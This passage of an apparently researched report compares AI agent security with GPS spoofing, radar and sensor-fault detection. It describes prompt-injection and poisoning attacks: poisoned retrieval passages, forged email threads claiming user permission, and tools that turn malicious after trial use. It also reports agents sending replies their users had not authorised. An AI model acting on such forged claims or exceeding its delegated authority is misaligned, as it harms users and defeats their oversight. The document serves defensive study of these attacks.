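It is hard to say how much of this protection came from randomness, because the team did not test the same markers in a fixed order. Long markers with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" also worked better than short ones, whether or not the attacker could predict them. In a preliminary test on GPT-3.5, five wordings of the system prompt gave success rates from 21% to 95% with the same list of markers. The attacks came from existing collections and variations on them, and the team left adaptive attackers for future work. All four models are now old. GPT-5.2 resisted 99.8%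 of familiar instruction injections with no added defence, so random markers probably add little against those.

### Fetching a page under another identity

Besides hiding a number from the attacker, the agent can hide who is requesting a page. This could expose the servers described earlier, which send AI agents a malicious version of a page. The agent's software could fetch the page again through an ordinary browser on a different network and compare the two copies before the agent acts. If Harlow Print's website gives the agent one account number and gives a different one to the browser, which appears to be a customer in Leeds, the agent should hold the payment.

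The server then has a problem much like the jammer's, because it cannot tell which visits are checks. But the disguise has to be good and has to vary, or the server may learn to recognise it.

Honest websites also show different visitors different advertisements, prices and languages, so comparing whole pages would often raise false alarms. It makes more sense to compare only the detail the agent is about to rely on. Pages behind a login are harder to check, because the second visitor needs its own account. The method also catches only attackers who treat visitors differently, so it would miss a fake review or a stranger's malicious comment that looks the same to everyone.

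### Where unpredictability runs out

Software can add a nonce only where it can identify a distinct part of the data. Records have named fields and web pages have elements that software can number, but many tools return plain prose or loosely formatted documents. Choi and colleagues therefore consider the defence unsuitable for formats such as Markdown, which use headings and bold type instead of fields. Software can put a random marker at each end of such a document, but not around every claim inside it.

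A nonce can also leak. An agent might copy a field name that contains it into a public comment or a web address. An attacker may also coax the model into revealing it, as the researchers did with the tool-call markers. The web results above show how much harm a leak could do. The best precaution is to use a new value every time, as the Mark XII does. If the software chooses a fresh nonce for each tool output, an attacker who learns one can't use it to predict the next.

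Even a perfectly secret nonce doesn't show whether a statement is true. Suppose the clerk's agent sends Harlow Print a random code and asks the firm to quote it when confirming the invoice. If the agent sends the code in reply to a fraudster's email, the fraudster will quote it correctly. If it writes to the address in the supplier database, a correct reply shows that someone with access to that mailbox has read the message. This is useful, but the firm's accountant can quote the code and still send an inflated bill.

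## Do several sources protect against one false source?

Counting the leaflets in the company's storeroom would expose Harlow Print's inflated bill, whatever code the accountant quoted. Navigators and air forces also compare sources to catch false ones, and engineers have worked out how many false sources a system can tolerate. But comparing sources helps only if the attacker has not falsified the others too, which is often hard to know on the web.

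### Sensors that fail in different ways

Ships and aircraft often combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation. A computer adds these up to estimate how far the vehicle has moved from a known starting point. Inertial sensors need no radio signal, so a spoofer has no signal to counterfeit, but their errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a thousandth of a metre per second squared, the estimated position is off by about 2 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. A satellite fix may be off by a few metres, but its error does not grow over time. The system therefore uses satellite fixes to correct the inertial drift, and relies on the inertial sensors when it loses the satellite signal.

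A patient spoofer can exploit that correction. Psiaki and Humphreys point out that a false position will arouse suspicion if it moves away faster than inertial sensors normally drift. If it moves more slowly, the system can mistake the difference for ordinary drift and adjust a good inertial estimate to match a false satellite fix. A compass and a stable clock limit the spoofer in much the same way.

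A receiver can also check the satellites' signals against one another. It needs four signals to work out its position and time. With a fifth, it can usually detect that one is false, but it can't identify which, because almost any four will fit some position and time exactly. With six, it can leave out each signal in turn. Normally only the group of five without the false signal is consistent, so the receiver excludes that satellite and uses the rest.

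This works well against a faulty satellite, but not against a spoofer who counterfeits several signals together. Suppose a receiver picks up eight satellites, and a spoofer has replaced five of the signals with counterfeits consistent with a single false position. The five counterfeits are the largest consistent group, so a receiver that relied on that group would discard the three genuine signals. The satellites are thousands of kilometres apart, but all their signals enter the receiver through one antenna, where a single transmitter can overpower them. Psiaki and Humphreys did not describe the check in their survey because they considered it too weak against modern spoofers.

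### Acting on either detector or on both

A defender who combines two detectors has to decide what to do when only one of them reports something. *Electronic and Information Warfare* gives the example of an air force that watches for raids with a radar and an infrared sensor. If it launches fighters whenever either shows a blip, it will have more false alarms. If it waits for both, the enemy can get through by jamming just one.

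To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that each detector catches 90% of raids and gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet nights, and that the detectors' errors are independent.

| Rule for launching fighters | Raids caught | False alarms on quiet nights | Raids caught with the radar jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Either detector reports | 99% | 9.8% | 90% |
| Both detectors report | 81% | 0.3% | 0% |
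| Two of three detectors report | 97.2% | 0.7% | 81% |

A third detector is worth having because a majority rule improves on a single radar in every column. Air defences can run several radars on different frequencies, so that an enemy must jam each band to defeat them all.

The clerk's agent might pay only when the invoice and the supplier database give the same account number. A thief would then have to falsify both, but an error in either would hold up a genuine payment. This trade-off usually makes sense for payments, because a delay costs less than a theft.

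### Fewer than half

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out how many false sensors a control system can tolerate. They assumed that the attacker can make the captured sensors report anything. The task is to recover the true state of the system, such as the temperatures and pressures in a chemical plant, without knowing which sensors are false.

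No method can guarantee finding the true value once the attacker controls half the sensors. If two thermometers in a tank read 80 degrees and two read 60, either pair could be the false one. The false sensors must number fewer than half, so a system can tolerate at most two out of five, or two out of six.

A system needs enough redundancy to reach that limit. It can tolerate q false sensors only if any two different states of the system produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If they differed on only 2q, an attacker could alter half of those readings to match the wrong state, and the evidence would be evenly split. The sensors need not all measure the same thing, because readings taken over time also count, so two readings from a position sensor can check a speedometer. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all systems of the kind they studied reach the limit, but a real machine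 can be an exception. If only one gauge responds to the level in a fuel tank, an attacker needs to falsify only that gauge.

The result also assumes that the system follows a known linear model, that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, and that the other sensors have no random error. Even then, the most reliable method, which looks for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the readings, can be too slow for a large system. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors.

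An agent that searches the web has no such model, since no equation predicts which bank account a printer will use next. Anyone can also add to the agent's sources by publishing more web pages, whereas an outsider can't add thermometers to a plant's tank.

### Poisoned document collections

Many AI systems answer questions by first searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In 2024, Zou and colleagues presented PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds passages to the collection. Each passage must match the target question closely enough for the search to find it, and must also lead the model to the attacker's answer. In the standard example, a passage makes the system name Mount Fuji as the world's highest mountain. The passage contains no command, so it counts as false content in this report.

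One false passage can be enough to mislead a model. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested two small models with one poisoned passage among the ten retrieved. The models gave the attacker's answer to 37–80% of short questions.

Their defence, RobustRAG, keeps the poisoned passage away from the others. One version works as follows.

1. The system retrieves ten passages.
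2. It asks the model the question ten times, each time showing it only one passage, and drops any answer of "I don't know".
3. It extracts the keywords from each remaining answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer from the rest, without seeing any passage.

With ten usable answers, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two. A single poisoned passage adds only one to the count for "Fuji", even if it repeats the word a hundred times. The protection weakens when few passages contain an answer. With five usable answers, the threshold falls to one, so "Fuji" is kept.

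Because each passage has limited influence, Xiang and colleagues could calculate for each question whether any poisoned passage could turn a right answer into a wrong one. With one of ten passages corrupted, they could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, even against an attacker who knew the defence. These figures are minimums. In the attacks they ran, the models answered 51–72% of short-answer questions correctly, and the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time. With five of the ten passages corrupted, the guarantee disappeared, as it does when half the sensors in a plant are corrupted.

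RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. A more serious drawback is that the model never reads two passages together, so it could not easily answer a question that needs the order from one document and the delivery note from another. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for future work.

### Looking for documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts by getting a separate answer from each document. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets tie, it keeps the one the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads the chosen documents together, which makes longer answers much better.

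The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained an injected instruction. The questions come from the Natural Questions dataset, and another model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Method | Questions: no attack | Attack in top document | Attack in last document | Biographies: no attack | Attack in top document | Attack in last document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
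| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

With a perfect contradiction checker, the method would keep exactly the honest documents as long as they were in the majority. Real checkers make mistakes, so Shen and colleagues' main guarantee covers attackers who corrupt up to a fifth of the documents. The guarantee is strong only when there are many documents and the checker's errors are rare enough. The checker they used scored about 91% on an ordinary test and 70% on one designed to be difficult.

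They also assume that a malicious document will contradict the honest ones. This is reasonable for the question about the highest mountain, but a false detail that no other document mentions does not contradict them. A fake page could describe Harlow Print accurately and add a false bank account number, and the method would have no basis for dropping it.

The use of search rankings is also debatable. Shen and colleagues argue that a high rank is hard to fake because search engine developers have spent two decades countering manipulation. Xiang and colleagues had earlier refused to rely on rankings because attackers can manipulate them. Three researchers worked on both papers, so this is probably more a change of assumptions than a dispute. The newer assumption seems fair for popular questions. It seems weaker for a search for a small printing company's bank details, where a false page would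 have few honest pages to outrank.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) chooses among retrieved texts without asking the model about each one. The system retrieves eight texts, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and converts each group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the groups and gives the model a blend of the texts in the group at the cluster's centre.

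The guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups are free of poison. One poisoned text leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is enough, but two leave only 20. However many texts the system retrieves, groups of three can tolerate poison in only about a fifth of the texts, a much stricter limit than if only a majority of the texts had to be clean.

Within that limit, the results are good. On two small models, PoisonedRAG succeeded 18–48% of the time without a defence and 0–3% with PRA-RAG. With GPT-5-mini, four kinds of poisoning succeeded between 0% and 9% of the time. Without an attack, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 67% to 53% for one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, although Tan and colleagues say that accuracy without an attack is largely unaffected. They also report that PRA-RAG takes about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26–27 for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues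 had measured RobustRAG at under 2 seconds on short questions, so the set-up may explain as much of the gap as the methods do.

### Five sources and one attacker

All of these guarantees depend on a limit on how many documents the attacker controls. They do not establish that the limit holds, and a small chance that it fails can outweigh the protection the vote provides.

Suppose an agent consults five independent sources, each of which is false with probability 10%, and accepts what the majority says. At least three must be false to mislead it:

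P = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The agent faces a false majority about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% if it had asked one source. Now add a 5% chance that one attacker controls all five:

P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

The figure rises to about 5.8%, and most of it now comes from the single attacker. Adding sources barely helps if the attacker could control those as well. With 25 sources, the chance that most are false by accident is less than one in a million, but the total is still 5%. Keeping the original five sources but halving the chance that one attacker controls them all would lower the total to about 3.3%.

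The contrast is, if anything, larger than stated, because sources that are wrong by accident usually make different mistakes and so seldom form a majority for the same false answer. An attacker who controls all five sources can make them agree word for word.

### Copies that look like confirmations

Even honest sources are often less independent than they look. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 6,877 outlets and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample contained only about 28% of the collection and would have left out many of the matching articles. Of the 150 matching pairs they classified, 52 were the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 27 were false matches.

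They then tested whether language models treat copies as extra evidence. The models read false claims about invented people, so they had no prior knowledge to draw on. Each model judged the same claims under several conditions, including after reading one report and after reading three identical reports from different invented outlets.

| Model | Accepted after one report | After three copies | After three copies, with a note that they were reprints of one story |
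|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The copies swayed the two small models, and the warning did not help. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% could have been chance, and the warning worked perfectly. But when the three reports used different wording, Gemini accepted every false claim, and it still accepted 36% of them when warned that the reports were rewrites of one story. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can reword a story as easily as copy it.

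Software can remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues placed claims in a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model, phi4, only one report from each group of copies. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites. When the rewrites added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34%. The filter does not catch a lie that outlets agree on and write up separately, and Metales and colleagues leave this problem open.

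An attacker can create such outlets cheaply, because a domain name costs a few pounds a year and a language model can fill each site with different articles. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a second site. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), an experiment on conflicting sources, reports that models normally preferred a government source to a social media post. Repeating the post's claim reversed that preference in every model tested, even when the repetition came from the same account.

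When a model reads several sources together, one persuasive source can outweigh the rest. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes tests on six models in which one source disagreed with all the others. Adding a method and statistics to that source's claim turned it from the least influential source into the most influential, and impossible statistics worked almost as well as valid ones. A source's apparent origin also matters. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were particularly likely to follow a false claim that appeared to be the official result of a lookup tool. A forged record, like the fake email from the finance director, could therefore influence a model more than several accurate web pages.

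### Asking a second model

A company could instead have several models read the invoice, and pay only if they agree. This would help when one model makes a mistake that the others don't. But different developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models are likely to share some mistakes, which an attacker can look for. Dziemian and colleagues found that, in the 2026 competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on the other models.

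Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of deceiving each of two models. If the models fail independently, the attack has a 0.25% chance of deceiving both. If 60% of the attacks that deceive the first model also deceive the second, that chance is 3%, twelve times as high.

A second model may add no protection against false content. If both models read the same invoice for 10,000 leaflets, they share one source, and neither has evidence of how many leaflets arrived.

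### Where the clerk can find an independent source

A practical way to test two sources is to ask what an attacker would have to control to falsify both. An attacker who controls a single mailbox may be able to falsify both an invoice and a matching email thread. Falsifying an invoice and the agent's own notes may only require control of the email from which the agent copied the account number in March.

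The company's bank has a separate record of the account that received the last payment to Harlow Print. Nobody can change that record by sending an email or publishing a web page. The record can show that the account number on the invoice is new, but not whether Harlow Print has changed banks.

A phone call can settle that, provided the clerk uses a number the company had before the invoice arrived. The number printed on a fraudulent invoice would reach the fraudster. The supplier database is a better source, unless suppliers can change their phone numbers through the same web form as their bank details. In that case, the clerk should take the number from an old contract.

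The phone call would not expose the inflated bill, because the accountant who wrote it might answer the phone. Somebody would have to count the leaflets to find out that the bill was inflated.

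## Can an agent detect deception by checking whether its observations fit together?

If a bill says 10,000 leaflets were delivered, there should be 10,000 leaflets in the storeroom, and counting them can show that the bill is wrong. Navigation computers and radars constantly make similar comparisons. They use the laws of motion to predict roughly what the next measurement should be, and treat a large difference as a sign of trouble. The laws of motion don't predict what an agent's emails and web pages will contain, so it is less clear what the agent should expect of them.

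### Predicting the next measurement

Suppose a ship is steaming north at 7 metres per second. After a minute it should be 420 metres farther north, and its navigation computer can compare the next satellite fix with that predicted position.

1. The computer predicts the new position from the last estimate, the compass and the speed.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the satellite fix. The difference is the residual, r.
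3. It compares the residual with σ, the typical size of honest errors, by calculating q = (r/σ)².
4. If q exceeds a threshold, the computer raises an alarm or rejects the fix. Otherwise it uses the fix to correct its estimate, and the cycle starts again.

If σ is 10 metres, a fix 15 metres from the prediction gives a q of 2.25, and a fix 480 metres away gives 2,304. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 9 would cause a false alarm about once in 370 tests. Engineers usually choose an acceptable false alarm rate and derive the threshold from it.

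Günther (2014) writes in *A Survey of Spoofing and Counter-Measures* that comparisons of this kind can address many spoofing threats. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes tests on ordinary phones that compared satellite fixes with data from the phones' inertial sensors. Strong spoofing reliably pushed the difference between the two above the detection threshold, but the difference also grew when satellite signals were weak or bounced off nearby surfaces. A higher threshold would avoid false alarms in those conditions, but it would also let a spoofer cause larger errors without being detected.

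### When the model is wrong

Radars can apply a similar test to an aircraft's movements. According to *Electronic and Information Warfare*, echoes from a real aircraft fluctuate and show realistic accelerations, while a simple jammer's copies are more or less steady. A radar can use this difference to reject false targets, but its designers must first decide which accelerations are realistic.

Some of them decided wrongly because they had not anticipated how quickly the MiG-29, a Soviet fighter, could lose speed by pulling up sharply in level flight. Its pilots could use this manoeuvre to break a radar's lock without any false signal, because the radar's model of what aircraft can do was too narrow to include it. A broader model would have kept its lock on the MiG but accepted more false targets. Processors are also now fast enough to generate false echoes that move realistically.

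Likewise, an agent that expected suppliers never to change banks would sometimes reject a genuine account number.

A good model also doesn't help if nobody acts on the residual. Bhatti and Humphreys recount the grounding of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* in June 1995, which involved no attack. The cable to its GPS antenna came loose soon after it left Bermuda, and the crew didn't notice that the GPS unit had switched to dead reckoning. The ship drifted 31 kilometres off course. Near Nantucket the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, because the GPS had always been reliable. The ship ran aground minutes after a lookout reported blue and white water ahead.

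### Drifting under the threshold

An attacker who knows about the residual test can keep every residual small. The Texas group did this to the yacht by making it appear to drift with an ocean current. Bhatti and Humphreys treat false drifts of 0.1 to 1 metre per second as plausible currents. The computer may include part of the false movement in its own estimates, as with inertial drift.

How often the computer runs the test affects whether it detects a drifting false position. At half a metre per second, the position moves only half a metre between tests one second apart, which is tiny compared with the receiver's normal error of several metres. Between tests 100 minutes apart, it moves three kilometres, which is easy to detect. But an attacker who shifts the position at one metre per second covers three kilometres in 50 minutes, and may start and finish between two of those tests.

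Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that testing about every 100 minutes was the best compromise for a ship that must stay within three kilometres of its route and can accept one false alarm a month. Even then, an attacker who chose the most effective drift speed had a 67% chance of taking the ship past the limit unnoticed.

Another remedy is to combine residuals over time, since ordinary errors tend to cancel out and a steady drift does not, but this also takes time. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reports that one such test needed 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 metres per second. By then the false position was 75 metres out, enough to put a car on the wrong road. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that detectors should assess the size of the residual separately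 from how it is changing. It also warns that systems combining several sensors may remain vulnerable to spoofing that fits their assumptions about how vehicles move.

This kind of drift also works on invoices. Suppose the clerk's agent flags any bill more than 10% above the previous one, and Harlow Print raises its £900 monthly bill by 5% each month. The agent never flags a bill, but after a year the company is paying £1,616 for the same leaflets. The agent should compare each bill with the contract price, which doesn't change.

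An attacker can also build up trust gradually. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attacker-supplied tools that behave well while an agent tries them out and turn harmful only at the final step. In one example, a search tool answers three trial calls normally and becomes harmful only if the agent then asks it to export results with cross-checking switched off.

The three trial calls included a check that the tool returned the right object with the right checksum, a short number computed from the data. With only one or two trial calls, a defender could barely distinguish malicious tools from harmless ones. Yan and colleagues trained a model to use the earlier calls when judging the final action. Their best version accepted 4.2% of malicious actions and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones. On unfamiliar kinds of task, a combined score that penalises both errors fell from 84.2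 to 56.9 out of 100, because the signs of malicious action the model had learned from its training examples only partly applied there.

### False data that leaves no residual

An attacker who controls enough of the measurements does not need to be patient. Suppose a tank has three thermometers that should all read about 80 degrees, and a computer estimates the temperature by averaging their readings.

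| Attack | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9, 80.0, 80.1 | 80.0 | −0.1, 0.0, +0.1 |
| Add 5 to the first | 84.9, 80.0, 80.1 | 81.7 | +3.2, −1.7, −1.6 |
| Add 5 to all three | 84.9, 85.0, 85.1 | 85.0 | −0.1, 0.0, +0.1 |

Changing one thermometer produces large residuals. Changing all three makes the estimate wrong by 5 degrees and leaves every residual exactly as it was.

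Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this in general for systems with a linear model. Let x be the true state of the system, z the meter readings and e the honest errors. A matrix H gives what each meter should read in any state, so that

z = Hx + e

The control centre calculates an estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large. The attacker picks any error c and adds Hc to the readings, which is exactly how the readings would change if the state really had changed by c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

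(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attacker's contribution cancels out. In the tank example, H is a column of three ones and c is 5. A satellite spoofer who calculates every fake signal from one false position relies on much the same cancellation.

Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker can always do this by controlling more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n is the number of unknown quantities. With three thermometers measuring one temperature, that means controlling all three. Power grids can be much easier to attack, because each unknown quantity affects only a few meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled 10 could usually give one estimated quantity a false value of their choice.

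The attack would be difficult to carry out on a real grid because the attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and tamper with meters that are often inside guarded substations. Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model, which is less accurate for large grids, and they acknowledge that experienced operators might notice something odd.

The proof also suggests a defence, which is to protect some of the sensors. If the attacker cannot alter one of the thermometers, adding 5 to the other two makes their readings visibly disagree with the third. A grid needs more protected meters than a tank does, but far fewer than all of them.

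### Illusory attacks

Honest measurements vary, and an attacker can hide in that variation. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with rewards. Earlier attacks altered an agent's observations to do as much damage as possible. An illusory attack does as much damage as it can while keeping the observations statistically close to normal:

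minimise the agent's reward, subject to KL(normal ‖ attacked) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily anyone could tell two patterns of observations apart. If it is zero, no test can do better than guessing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that sees which of two states it is in and must choose the matching action. State A occurs a third of the time and state B two thirds. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the agent's average reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack. A subtler attacker always shows B when the true state is A, but shows A only half the time when the true state is B. The agent then sees A a third of the time, as it would without an attack. This attack is undetectable but does slightly less damage, reducing the average reward to 1/6.

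The same trick works on moving objects. In one simulated task, the agent balances a pole on a cart. The attacker picks a false but plausible starting position and calculates how the pole would have moved from there, given the agent's actions. The agent sees this perfectly realistic motion instead of the real pole's.

Across four simulated control tasks, an automatic detector caught earlier types of attack nearly every time but rarely caught illusory attacks that a program had learned to produce. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks easily spotted the earlier attacks, but were about as likely to find the illusory attacks suspicious as videos with no attack. A sample of ten is too small to rule out a modest difference between those last two.

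Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter anything the agent observes and knows how the agent's surroundings behave. They conclude that better software detectors may not be enough, and recommend protecting the channels through which observations arrive. Someone who emails the clerk's agent controls much less of what it observes, but the agent also has much less information to check an email against.

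### Does text have any physics?

Schneier and Raghavan argue in an essay on Schneier on Security that agents lack the physical constraints that protected fighter pilots. A radar return came from something physically present, and tampering with it required physical access. By contrast, "text can claim anything, and images can show impossibilities."

This somewhat overstates radar's advantage, since a jammer's false echo is also a physical signal. But physics rules out some false signals and makes others harder to produce. If a jammer can't predict a pulse, it can't send a false echo until the pulse arrives, and the yacht's crew knew their ship could not travel at 900 knots. By contrast, the printer can write 10,000 as easily as 6,000. An agent can check that the quantity times the price equals the total, but a dishonest accountant can make false figures pass that check.

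Models don't always use the available contradictions, either. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to judge claims using ten retrieved passages. Without an attack, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. With one poisoned passage, 40.2% of the definite verdicts were wrong, and with five, 57.9% were. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

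Schneier and Raghavan also doubt that checksums, signatures and audit logs can establish what a text means. They are right, but many of an agent's questions are simpler, such as whether a payment left the account. For these, the agent often has a hard check, meaning a comparison with a record or result that the attacker's words cannot change.

| Hard check | Deception it can expose | What it leaves open |
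|---|---|---|
| The bank's record of balances and payments | An email claiming that the company never sent last month's payment | Whether the account that received the money belongs to the right firm |
| A file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does | A contract that someone has altered since the company approved it | Whether the approved version was honest |
| Running a program's tests | A comment claiming that a fix works when it doesn't | Whether the code also does harm that no test looks for |
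| The software's own log of tool calls | A forged record of a code review that never took place | Whether what a tool returned was true |

These checks have an advantage over the ship's residual test because they involve no measurement error that could mask a deception. If the account held £12,000 and the agent has paid out £900, it should hold £11,100 once the software has allowed for any other transactions, and even a penny's difference needs an explanation.

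The log is probably the most underused of the four. In the forged-history attack by Choi and colleagues, a coding agent merged malicious code because the forged history indicated that it had already inspected the code. The software had no record of that inspection. A program would have stopped the attack if it had blocked the merge until the log showed that the agent had fetched the code. By counting the messages that the mail service returned, a program could also detect when the model has mistaken one message for two.

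A log would help against another attack that Zhan and colleagues tried, in which fake academic papers cited one another in a circle. GPT-4o entered such traps in 94.6% of runs. An ordinary program could use the log to detect that the agent had returned to a paper, whether or not the agent believed its contents.

A program, rather than the model, has to make these comparisons, because a model that misreads a forged record may also misread the log. The attacker must also be unable to write to the reference. A hash gives no protection if it comes from the same email as the file, and neither do tests that the attacker can edit. Running unfamiliar code is dangerous, so the tests should run on an isolated machine, but malicious code may still detect that it is being tested and hide its malicious behaviour, as the tools that Yan and colleagues studied did.

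### Emails that claim permission

Many claims in an ordinary inbox are harder to check. An email might say that the department head has approved a refund, or that the user has already agreed to something. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) examines how agents handle such claims, using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. The paper applies the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker can make a forbidden action look appropriate by supplying a false answer to one of them.

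They first generated 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails that differed in a single clause. In one pair, about a supplier contract, the first email claimed that company rules had already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. The second said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contained a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions".

Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, then scored all 8,400 emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. These results are unsurprising because the classifiers detect the vocabulary of instruction injection, and the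 emails had none. The classifiers also received only the email, but the claims were false because of what the user had said elsewhere.

In the next test, two models that could send replies received the emails. Some users had asked only for a summary, so the right response was to send nothing, but others had authorised replies. SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | Summary only: neutral email | Summary only: claims permission | Replies authorised: neutral email | Replies authorised: claims permission |
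|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | sent 49.8% | sent 54.0% | sent 97.3% | sent 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | sent 85.1% | sent 88.2% | sent 99.7% | sent 99.8% |

The false claim added only three or four percentage points. Most of the failure came from a general tendency to send replies the user had not asked for, which SecAlign's training seems to have made worse. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 conventional injections, but Llama reported 89.8% of them to the user as suspicious, while SecAlign reported only 54.6%.

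More capable models resisted the original emails well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly replied in only 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the emails, knowing the target's standing instructions and getting feedback after each failure. With up to three series of 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios. The first email in a series worked 61.4% of the time.

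The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. In one case, the original email claimed that permission had been given, and the target model identified this as an outsider's assertion and labelled it a prompt injection. When the email was rewritten to include a quoted thread in which the user, Michelle, appeared to say the same thing herself, the model treated it as something she had "explicitly stated". Other forged messages were dated after a real restriction, so the user seemed to have changed her mind.

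The best emails also worked, unchanged, on models the attacker had not practised on. They succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The study did not cover the newer models released since.

The attack was easier because the target's instructions told it to act autonomously and not to ask the user whether to send a reply. Asking would have exposed most of the forgeries. A program might also have exposed them by searching Michelle's sent mail for the message she supposedly wrote. If the message isn't there, she may have written from another account, but the agent should at least hold the reply.

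In a variation, the attacker was supposed to use only persuasion, such as a warning that delay would harm the user. The attack rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. The attacker sometimes broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed, so this figure overstates how well persuasion alone works.

Two further experiments had no attacker. In the first, a user delegated certain tasks, and the agent later received a request outside them. With no history, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests. After it had seen a few legitimate requests, the share fell to 7.0%. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. Like a ship's past positions, the history gave the agent something to compare the new request with. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker could shape this history too, slowly shifting what the agent treats as normal.

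The second experiment put an authorised request and an unauthorised one in the same email thread. GPT-5.2 wrongly wrote to an outside contact in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

### Why no fixed policy can block every false claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that these failures reflect a limit on what any agent can do. Suppose an email says that an important client has been waiting since Monday and will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting today. Confirming helps the user if the claim is true, but if it is false, the same email is an attack. An agent will be manipulated if it always believes such claims, and it will sometimes lose the user a client if it never does.

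They give a short proof. Take two situations, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. Suppose that the agent sees exactly the same thing in both, including its history, its tool outputs and the results of any checks. Whatever its policy, it must then act with the same probability, p, in each. The chance that it carries out the attack is p, and the chance that it blocks the legitimate action is 1 − p, so

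p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more. Acting at random doesn't help, and neither does a more intelligent model.

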